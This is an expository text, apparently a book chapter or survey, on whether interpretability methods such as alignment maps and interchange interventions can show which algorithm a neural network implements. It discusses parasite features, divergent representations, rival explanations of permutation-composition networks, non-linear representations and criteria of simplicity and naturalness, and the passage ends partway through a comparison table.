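An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it uses one direction to push hidden states along another, although the two directions are causally independent in the network.

Their example is the false rule that a feminine subject takes a plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent language model follows this rule. Suppose a network's hidden state is (g, n), where g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. The network uses a plural verb when n is positive, regardless of g.

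Now choose the coordinates u = g and v = n − 2g. This map is linear and invertible, since g = u and n = v + 2u. Treat u as the algorithm's variable for gender and swap it between inputs:

| Base | Source | u, v after the swap | g, n after the swap | Network's verb | Verb under the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Masculine | −1, 1 | −1, −1 | Singular | Singular |
| Masculine | Feminine | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | Plural | Plural |
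| Feminine | Masculine | −1, −3 | −1, −5 | Singular | Singular |
| Feminine | Feminine | 1, −3 | 1, −1 | Singular | Plural |

In the second row, v has to stay at 1 while u rises from −1 to 1, so n rises from −1 to 3. The network appears to use gender to choose the verb only because the map ties n to g.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever there are a discriminative and a steering direction that are not parallel and the hidden states are well enough separated. The last condition is

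gap / spread > (reach + δ_steer) / (2 × δ_disc)

Here, reach is the largest distance of any hidden state from zero along the steering direction, and gap is the smallest distance of any state from a steering threshold. Spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction. The condition ensures that a single multiplier is large enough to push states across the boundary when the classes differ and small enough to keep them on the same side when the classes agree. In the example, the multiplier is 2, so if the feminine subjects had values of g between 0.9 and 1.1, swaps among them would move n by at most 0.4, and n would stay negative.

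The fourth row is a counterexample to the theorem as stated, which is that the network matches the algorithm for every pair of inputs. When the two inputs are of the same class, the proof shows only that swapping leaves the network's output unchanged. Like the theorem about arbitrary maps, this one therefore needs the assumption that the network already gives the algorithm's answers. Without it, the proof shows the right effect only for swaps between classes.

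### The stricter theorem for rotations

A rotation has less freedom because swapping one of its coordinates reads and writes along the same direction, as in the formula at the start of the section, so the swap cannot amplify a small difference. In the example, the direction that changes n the most is halfway between g and n. Swapping along it with a feminine source moves a masculine base from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which is on the boundary and does not produce a plural verb. If g were −3 or 3 instead of −1 or 1, the same swap would move n from −1 to 2.

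The theorem for rotations accordingly requires the classes to be much further apart:

δ_disc > reach + δ_steer

The theorem also requires the states within a class to vary by less than twice the gap along both directions together. (The proof builds its rotation from the difference of the two directions, which moves the state the wrong way. Using their sum gives the result the theorem needs.) Like the first theorem, it requires the network to agree with the algorithm before any swap. The conditions are stricter, but a network with a strongly separated feature can meet them.

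### Experiments on gender and addition

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The swap copies the first of these two coordinates. They compared these maps with ordinary rotations.

The first experiment tested the false gender rule on Pythia-1b, which handles both gender and verb number competently. Training used 400 sentence pairs. At many layers, swaps with the more flexible map strongly shifted the verb's number on held-out sentences. Rotations had a weaker effect. For pairs with the same gender, the training target was no change, so the result shows that gender could steer the verb but doesn't show that the model matched the false rule on every swap.

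In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation did slightly better than the more flexible map, making the intended verb about 12 times more probable relative to the other verb. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations found parasite features in this model, but it is hard to see what else the rotations could have found, since nobody thinks GPT-2 follows the gender rule.

The model's ordinary answers already refute a false grammar rule, so the second experiment used a plausible algorithm that matches the model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and Mueller and colleagues had proposed in an interpretability benchmark that it uses a carry variable. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map appeared to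 find it.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by other amounts. It could for every number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, although a carry doesn't change the sum by 7 in any sensible account of addition. A high score for 10 is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a carry variable. These results don't prove that the alignment for 10 was spurious, since a map could also misuse a real carry variable.

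In a further test on Llama, the map learned to use a review's topic (food or entertainment) to control whether the model called the review positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives not seen in training, it multiplied the probability of the intended label relative to the other by about 37. Testing on new words therefore did not expose this map as spurious, though it had exposed the flexible maps on an untrained model.

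### Geometry and ablation

Since the maps use two coordinates, the results can be plotted on a plane. Sutter and colleagues moved the hidden states of randomly chosen prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed. For the gender rule and the carry, the two classes of prompts were separated along one diagonal, but both lay in the area where the output did not change. The areas where it did change were at opposite ends of the other diagonal. For a genuine feature, the grammatical number of the subject, each class lay inside the area that produced its own verb form.

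The (g, n) example shows the same difference. Subjects of both genders are in the singular region, at n = −1, and differ only in g. If gender controlled the verb, feminine subjects would have positive n. As in the copying network, swapping both coordinates together would have no effect, and only swapping part of the plane would.

A right angle between the two directions is a less reliable sign of causal independence, because an invertible linear map can change angles. Sutter and colleagues treat it as one indication among others and do not require it. They do not define causal independence formally, but they think it is generally enough that the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and verb number, or that moving along one does not affect how the other works.

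A swap tests whether changing some part of a network is sufficient to change its answer. To find out whether the part is necessary, researchers can use ablation, which removes it and measures what the network can still do. Sutter and colleagues removed the whole two-dimensional subspace found for the carry:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.1% |
| Without the subspace found by the map | 98.8% |
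| Without a random two-dimensional subspace (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Of the hundred possible pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that depended on this subspace for the carry should have made many more mistakes. The small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence against that dependence, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, as Sutter and colleagues note. The ablation also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, because the model might store the carry in several places or in a non-linear form that the map could not find. The same test can't be applied to the gender rule, because the model does not follow that rule.

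### Swaps that produce unusual states

Swaps can also mislead by putting a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. In the copying network, the spurious swap works only because it sets h2 to 2, although h2 is 0 on every input without the swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such states divergent representations and argues that they are common.

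Suppose the hidden states of one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and a swap copies the first coordinate of a source state into a base state. If the source is (r, 0) and the base is (0, r), the new state is (r, r), which is outside the disc at about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, for most shapes, enough swaps will produce a state outside the natural range. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, because it already contains every combination of its coordinate values. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, all shifted states away from their natural distribution.

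Divergence is harmless for many purposes if later weights cancel it. If an intervention adds v to the state h, and the next weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the altered state has the same effect as the original. But a change that never reaches the output may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates pathways that are normally unused. These pathways can produce the behaviour that a hypothesis predicts, or change the network's behaviour in situations that the experiment does not test.

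As a partial remedy, they trained the alignment map with an added penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones. In a DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. A version restricted to the directions that carry the variable also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. They describe the method as a first step.

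A penalty of this kind may not prevent parasite features, because their steering direction can be one that the network normally uses. With the coordinates u = g and v = n − g, putting a feminine source into a masculine base gives g = 1 and n = 1. If plural subjects have n = 1, this is the ordinary state for "The women". Only the opposite swap takes n outside its natural range, to −3.

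## Several algorithms for the same network

Stricter tests can expose a spurious alignment, but several algorithms may still pass every test on the same network. Sutter and colleagues list this as a separate concern in *Parasite Features*. Philosophers call it computational indeterminacy, meaning that the system meets the conditions for several algorithms but not for all. The claim that a network implements an algorithm rules nothing out if implementation is trivial, but if the network is only indeterminate, it rules out most candidates without identifying one. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir treat triviality as the extreme case of indeterminacy, in which nothing restricts how one may group a system's states.

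### A gate that is both AND and OR

The usual example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts when both inputs are, and otherwise at 0. The gate computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1, and OR if 0 volts does:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | AND (5 V means 1) | OR (0 V means 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
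| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

However, neither assignment makes the gate compute exclusive-or, as long as the inputs and the output use the same labels.

Sprevak concluded from this example that we cannot say which computation the gate performs without knowing what its voltages represent. Oron Shagrir had used a harder case, in which the ambiguity does not come from swapping labels. In the version that Papayannopoulos and colleagues give, the gate distinguishes low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. To describe it in 0s and 1s, one has to group the middle voltage with the low one or with the high one:

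| Inputs, in either order | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | High | 0, 1 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middle, high | High | 0, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | Middle | 1, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

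The gate computes exclusive-or under one grouping and OR under the other. Shagrir holds that such a device implements all these functions at once but normally computes only one, and that what its states represent determines which one. He defends the general argument in a chapter of *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022).

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, accepts that nothing physical makes the two-voltage gate an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but he thinks its computation does not have to be either. The table of voltages distinguishes the gate from its mirror image, which outputs 5 volts unless both inputs are at 0, and Dewhurst thinks this is enough to identify the computation. On this view, two devices that add the same numbers perform different computations if one distinguishes three voltages and the other only two. Dewhurst concedes that his view may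 imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation. Interpretability researchers could hardly accept this, because they want to be able to say that two networks with different activations use the same algorithm.

A neural network is less ambiguous than an isolated gate because the task fixes what the inputs and outputs mean. Only labels inside the network can be swapped, often with no real effect. If B1 and B2 both used 1 for "different" instead of "same", the last step of the pairs algorithm would not change, since it only checks whether they are equal. Grouping is a bigger problem, because a neuron's activation can take many values and a researcher has to decide where to divide them.

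### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, A and B, using two hidden layers of three neurons. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they removed neurons and connections in every combination and kept the circuits that still gave perfect answers. They then looked for logic gates that matched the remaining neurons, using a cut-off to turn each neuron's activation into 0 or 1.
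- Starting from an algorithm, they took a logical formula for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate values with an IIA of 100%.

Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from algorithms, they tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each formula. One formula checks that the inputs are not both 1 and that at least one of them is. The other checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is:

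| A, B | Not both | At least one | Only A | Only B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are different procedures, and the interchange interventions did not choose between them.

Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from algorithms from 8 to 3,700, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the numbers stopped falling after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209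 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, so storing a value twice in a network raises its total. Many readings also differ only in the cut-off they use to divide a neuron's activations. In one circuit with 24 readings, a neuron in the second hidden layer is least active for the input 1, 1, more active for 0, 0, and most active when the inputs differ. With a cut-off of 0.777 it detects "not both", and with a cut-off of 0.987 it detects "exactly one". This is the same ambiguity as in the gate with three voltages. Some readings share a cut-off and differ only in the output they assign to a combination of signals that the neuron never receives.

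For another exclusive-or network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas, and only four passed. This is clearly indeterminacy and not triviality. They allowed only groups of neurons to stand for variables, whereas the proof that any algorithm for the task can be aligned with a network depends on arbitrary relabellings. The four formulas are also closely related:

1. NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)
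2. NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))
3. Formula 2, followed by AND (A OR B)
4. Formula 3 with 0 and 1 swapped in some intermediate values

Formula 2 uses the same neurons as formula 1 but swaps 0 and 1 in both intermediate values, as in the electronic gate example. This changes the last step from AND to an OR with its output reversed. Formulas 3 and 4 only add a check that never changes the answer. Four researchers who each reported a different formula would be describing nearly the same process.

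Méloux and colleagues argue that whether several explanations are a problem depends on what people want from an explanation. If it only has to predict and control the network's behaviour, more than one may be acceptable. If there should be exactly one, the current criteria are too weak. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one.

### Two inputs that are always equal

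Causal abstraction can also fail to identify which input a network uses. Suppose a small network copies its two inputs, X1 and X2, into separate hidden neurons, so that X3 = X1 and X4 = X2. Its output X5 copies X3, so the network uses X1 and ignores X2. However, researchers test it only on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The proposed algorithm has one input Y1, which it copies to Y2 and then to the output Y3. The map matches Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, which is right, but it matches Y1 with X2, the input that the network ignores. Here are the network's values under this map, next to the algorithm's:

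| X1, X2 | Intervention | Network: X2, X3, X5 | Algorithm: Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | Set X3 and Y2 to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | Set X3 and Y2 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 (not tested) | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network and the algorithm match in every test, including the interventions on the hidden neuron. The interventions rule out a map that matches Y2 with X4, because changing X4 has no effect on the output. But "the network copies X1" and "the network copies X2" both pass, and only the two untested inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), distinguish them.

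Restricting the claim to cases where X1 equals X2 would remove its false predictions, but it would still be wrong about which input causes the output. Every causal account depends on some range of inputs, and for any finite set of tests, it is possible to build a network that passes them all and behaves differently on the next input. Here, though, the claim is wrong about what happens on the tested inputs themselves. In a network this small, a researcher can find the mistake by trying the input 1, 0 or looking at the weights. It is harder to notice when two features of a text occur together in every example the researcher has collected.

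### Two algorithms for combining permutations

In one well-studied case, two research teams trained the same kind of network on the same task and reported different algorithms. The network has one hidden layer with ReLU activations, and its task is to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. A list of five items has 120 permutations. The network receives two of them, a and b, and has to name the permutation ab, which has the same effect as doing b and then a. Mathematicians call such a collection of reversible operations a group and call combining them multiplication.

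Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Their algorithm uses what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every permutation g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and here it is largest when c = ab.

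The simplest useful representation is a single number, 1 if a permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The traces for these two accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores for possible answers. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden layer. Removing the part of the hidden layer that encodes the standard ρ(ab) raised the network's loss (the error that training reduces) from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

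Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the single number that marks a permutation as even or odd. They concluded that neurons instead track certain sets of permutations, called cosets, such as all those that move item 5 to position 1.

One of their example neurons checks whether ab moves item 5 to position 1. The permutation b moves item 5 to some position p, and a moves whatever is in some position q to position 1. The product therefore moves item 5 to position 1 exactly when p equals q. The neuron adds two numbers, one for p and one for q:

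| Position | Number if p is this position | Number if q is this position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when p and q are the same. If p is 2 and q is 4, for example, the sum is −4. ReLU turns this into 0, which is also the neuron's output for a match, but another neuron with all the signs reversed outputs 4. There are 25 questions of this kind, one for each item and position, and their answers together identify the permutation.

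Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 trained networks. Removing the neurons that did not follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them and reduced it only to 99% and 98% in the other two. Reversing the sign of both numbers in every neuron left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one of them reduced it to 0%, because the numbers no longer cancelled for a match. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only when the sum is zero. As their account predicts, this reduced the average error, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect this.

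Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits both accounts. The trace of a permutation's standard matrix is the number of items it leaves in place, minus 1. The permutation abc⁻¹ leaves one item in place for each item that ab and c move to the same position, so scoring c by the trace of abc⁻¹ is the same as counting the items on which c agrees with ab and subtracting 1. The correct answer agrees on all five items and scores 4, while a permutation that differs from it by one swap agrees on three and scores 2. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version, which explains why the network's scores would correlate with the traces even if it never multiplied matrices.

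The recovered matrices have a similar explanation. The 25 answers, written as a 5 × 5 grid of 0s and 1s, form a matrix that represents ab. A linear change of coordinates converts this matrix into the standard matrix and a constant. If the hidden layer encodes these answers, one can decode ρ(ab) from it no matter how the network computed them.

The two accounts therefore agree about the scores and largely about what information the hidden layer contains. They could be read as descriptions at different levels if neither made a claim about how the network obtains ρ(ab). But Chughtai and colleagues claim that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, and Stander and colleagues deny it, so the accounts conflict on this step. Stander and colleagues also argue that the algorithms cannot be equivalent, because permutations of five items have 156 subgroups (the smaller groups from which the cosets come)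 but far fewer basic representations. In some cases, neurons that used the same subgroup matched different representations in different training runs. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits, although they behave identically.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tried to unify the two accounts. They found structure in the networks that neither account had described, and they tested their own explanation with a compact proof. Such a proof uses an explanation to establish a lower bound on a network's accuracy without running it on every input, which for permutations of five items would be 14,400 pairs. Gross et al., in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had studied small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers and found that more faithful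 explanations gave tighter bounds.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not prove any useful bound using only the earlier explanations. With their own explanation, they obtained strong evidence for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit that explanation. These results did not settle the dispute between matrix multiplication and cosets, because a failed proof may mean only that an explanation is incomplete or that nobody has found the right way to use it. A successful proof is still better evidence than a correlation between scores, because it covers every input.

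Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences between networks. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found that they did not all use the same representations. Networks that do not fit the unified explanation may have learned a different algorithm, in which case no single algorithm describes every network trained on this task.

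## Restricting the map: linearity, simplicity and naturalness

Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open which maps their definition of implementation allows. If it allows every bijection, almost any network implements any algorithm that gives the same answers. The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps, by allowing only linear ones, preferring simple ones, or requiring that the states a map groups together have something real in common.

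### Why researchers use linear maps

Every later part of a network receives the hidden state through weights, so if a variable lies along one direction, a single neuron in the next layer can read it directly. If recovering the variable takes a non-linear decoder, the network would still have to do that decoding before using the variable. Neuroscientists use a similar heuristic when they fit linear maps between brain recordings and computational models, although some think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive and others think they are too strict.

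Most interpretability research on language models also considers only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, and note that all of them assume the causal structure, if it exists, will be found with linear maps.

Requiring a linear map does little unless the rule also limits what happens after the weighted sum. Their definition requires the map to be linear but leaves researchers free to group the values of each new coordinate as they like. If a layer copies two input bits x and y, the sum x + 2y is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and grouping 1 with 2 and 0 with 3 gives the exclusive-or. A linear map followed by free grouping can therefore decode almost any function of the input from a layer that keeps the inputs distinct. Interventions usually expose such a map, because the network's later layers do not group the values in the same way. A claim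 that rests on decoding alone needs a stricter rule, such as a single cut-off for each coordinate.

### Variables that a linear map cannot isolate

The clearest counterexample comes from Róbert Csordás and colleagues' *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, which update one hidden state as they read a sequence item by item, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude. When the same symbol occurred at several positions, all its occurrences lay on a single line in the space of hidden states. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations.

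A version with one number shows the difficulty. Let each of two symbols be +1 or −1, and let the hidden state be h = first + 0.1 × second:

| First symbol | Second symbol | h |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 |

A cut-off at 0 recovers the first symbol, but no single cut-off recovers the second, which alternates as h increases. Swapping h between two runs copies both symbols, so a linear map offers no way to change the second alone. A network can still use the second symbol, but it has to find the first, subtract it, and check the sign of what remains. The argument from weighted sums applies only to what one neuron can read in one step, and a network has many neurons and often many steps. Csordás and colleagues found that their smallest networks used only this nonlinear scheme, while larger ones had linear representations, so limited space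 may have forced the smallest networks into it.

Researchers disagree about whether large language models do anything similar. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, in *Parasite Features*, see growing evidence of non-linear encoding. They cite, among others, Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which reports that models place numbers along a helix.

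Part of this disagreement is about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction represents the weekday, but the circle lies in a plane, so a rotation that assigns two coordinates to the variable can copy the weekday from one run to another. Geiger, Harding and Icard count such features as linear with more than one dimension. The circle refutes the assumption of one direction per variable, but a linear map can still isolate the variable, unlike in the case of the onion.

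Failed linear searches are also ambiguous. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello and needed a non-linear probe to read off which squares were black and which were white. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe worked if it asked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. Colour is much like an exclusive-or of that variable and whose turn it is, so the first team had been looking for the wrong variable. Similarly, when rotations failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, the model might have stored the carry non-linearly or had no such variable. A method that assumes linear storage cannot distinguish these possibilities, and for the same reason its successes do not show that networks store everything linearly.

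### Simplicity and the length of a map

One response to gerrymandered maps is to try to measure how contrived they are. In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) proposes ranking rival interpretations of a physical system by their complexity. An interpretation is a pair of functions, one from states of the system to states of an abstract machine and the other from inputs to the machine to interventions on the system. It must translate true statements about what the machine would do in other circumstances into true statements about the system. Among the interpretations that meet this requirement, the best is the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

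Putnam's map does badly on this measure. The total states in a group have nothing in common, so a program for the map may have to list them. If the rock contains a clock, a program can avoid the list and handle a run of any length by reading the time t and running the automaton for t steps, but that program contains the automaton. Millhouse compares the length of a map with K(M), the complexity of the machine M, which allows complicated machines longer maps. If a map is about as long as a program for the machine, as it may be when it uses the clock, it may simply be running the machine, and the rock contributes nothing. Aaronson's requirement that a translator be too weak to solve the problem itself rests on a similar idea.

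A simplicity requirement also handles a case that troubled Chalmers, a computer whose virtual memory gives values no fixed location. David Joslin had argued that such ordinary design features make even genuine maps complex. In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity, because the computer records where each value is, so a short rule can find it.

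The measure has two weak points, the choice of language and the cut-off. The length of the shortest program depends on the language, or strictly on which universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any other's program) serves as the reference. Changing the reference machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most a constant, the length of a program that simulates the old machine on the new one. This constant hardly matters for very long programs, but it could determine the result for the pairs algorithm, because the values of B1, B2 and C for all sixteen inputs take only 48 bits to write down, less than the description of most machines. Someone could also choose a language with a one-symbol command for any given map. Researchers can find only upper limits on Kolmogorov complexity, because no program can compute it in general.

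The comparison with K(M) also causes trouble for small algorithms. The rotation that DAS learned for the 16-neuron pairs network has 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 adjustable angles. At 16 bits each, they take 1,920 bits, forty times the size of the algorithm's table, and even at 4 bits each they would take 480. The map is long because it has to find variables that the network spreads over all its neurons, not because it performs the algorithm's computation. The decoder that computes an exclusive-or from two copied bits needs only two neurons and a few weights. Length alone would therefore favour this decoder over the rotation, even though the decoder does the computation that is supposed to happen in the network.

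Millhouse treats implementation as a matter of degree, and he considers variants with a threshold but does not endorse one. A researcher can use his account to rank two interpretations of the same system, but not to decide whether the better one is good enough. The top-ranked interpretation may also be of little use, because the simplest map leaves every neuron as it is and yields only the true but unexplanatory claim that the network implements its own complete description.

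### The non-linear representation dilemma

Machine-learning researchers usually plot accuracy against complexity rather than use a single measure of length. Tiago Pimentel and others did this for probes in *Pareto Probing* (2020). For alignment maps, such a curve separates trained from untrained networks, since rotations aligned well only with the fully trained 410M Pythia model.

A map's complexity depends on its width, its depth and the number of coordinates assigned to each variable, and there is no agreed way to combine these into one number. When Sutter and colleagues aligned the pairs network using single-layer reversible networks, accuracy rose with both the width of the map and the number of coordinates they assigned to each variable. Linear maps can also have many parameters. A rotation of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-number hidden state has 8,386,560 free parameters, although swapping a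 single direction uses only 4,095 of them.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables a network stores non-linearly, and they rely on an assumption their method cannot check. If they drop the restriction, sufficiently flexible maps can align almost any network with almost any algorithm, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. The dispute about probes left the same question open.

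They advise deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to think that a network stores the relevant features linearly should use linear maps, and others will have to accept some trade-off. The reason has to come from outside the alignment search, since a linear search would find only linear variables. Csordás and colleagues' result suggests that the network's capacity could provide one, because a network with plenty of room may be less likely to pack several variables into one direction.

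### Newman's objection and natural properties

The mathematician Max Newman identified the problem in 1928, sixty years before Putnam's theorem. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can learn from physics only the structure of the world, the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things are like. Newman replied that, on this view, we learn almost nothing from physics. Suppose someone claims that, among three pebbles p, q and r, some relation links a first to a second and the second to a third. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, then the set containing (p, q) and (q, r) is one, and the claim is true of any three things. We learn little more from it than how many pebbles there are. If the relation has to be "is heavier than", we must weigh the pebbles to find out whether the claim is true.

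*Computation in Context* applies the same construction to implementation. Suppose f matches groups of a system's physical states one to one with the states of a computational model M, whose transition rule is T_M. Define a rule T_P on the physical groups as follows:

T_P(s1) = s2 exactly when T_M(f(s1)) = f(s2)

The two structures now have the same form for any system with enough states. This result alone proves less than Putnam's theorem, because T_P is a defined rule that the system need not follow. Putnam had to match the rock's actual behavior, and causal abstraction also requires matching the effects of interventions.

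Newman's point still applies when the relations are fixed but the groups can be chosen freely. In the theorem about alignment maps, the network's weights fix the causal relations, but the decisive step of the proof is still a counting argument, which shows that there are always more hidden states available than the map has to assign.

David Lewis rejected the premise that all groupings are equal. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he distinguished natural properties, which mark real similarities, from the countless others, such as being either green or heavier than the Moon. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, perhaps mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Lewis's scale measures length, as Kolmogorov complexity does, but it also fixes the language of the definitions.

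Godfrey-Smith brought naturalness into the debate about functionalism as one way to limit which physical states can count as the same functional state. Such a limit should rule out disjunctive properties such as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7. It has to apply within one system at a time, because if a brain state and a chip state had to be physically alike to play the same role, brains and computers could never run the same algorithm.

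### What would be natural in a network

Lewis's scale does not suit neural networks. The same network can have the same activations on two kinds of chip but quite different patterns of charge, so a physical definition of "this neuron is at 0.5" would be long and would differ between chips. Researchers need a standard based on the network's own operations.

One candidate restriction is to allow only relabellings that keep the network's rules in the same form. In a layer with ReLU, one can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's activation by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. Since max(0, c × x) = c × max(0, x), the result is another ReLU network with the same outputs. A rotation generally doesn't preserve this form, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. By this standard, individual neurons are the natural variables of such a layer. Sutter and colleagues call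 the corresponding view the privileged bases hypothesis, and say that most of the evidence for it is indirect. The restriction would rule out the usual example of a successful alignment, which DAS found in the pairs network, because that alignment needs a rotation.

The residual stream of a transformer gives a different result. Components write to it and read from it through weights. If M is any invertible matrix, one can store M × h in place of h, multiply every writing weight matrix by M, and replace every reading matrix W with W × M⁻¹. Then

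(W × M⁻¹) × (M × h) = W × h

and the outputs stay the same, apart from the normalisation steps in real models. No set of axes is special here, and neither are distances or right angles, because M can change them. What survives is whether some weighted sum recovers a variable. This is the best case for linear maps as the natural class. Unfortunately, it favours all invertible linear maps, which find parasite features more easily than rotations do.

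Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging naturalness by prediction. They think an algorithm whose variables are native to a system should predict well what the system does with new inputs, and they see little hope of this if the variables are foreign to the way the system works. This makes naturalness testable, but only once the predictions can be checked against the system's behavior.

Methods that search for features without a proposed algorithm may not reveal the network's native variables. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a single sparse autoencoder feature could combine a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

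### The same cases under each rule

The table applies each rule to four doubtful cases and to one genuine variable, the second symbol in the onion example. The rock example involves no interventions, so its row concerns only the decoding map.

| Case | Only linear maps | Simpler maps rank higher | Only natural groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's rock | Admitted, with enough measurements | Ranked low, except for tiny automata | Excluded |
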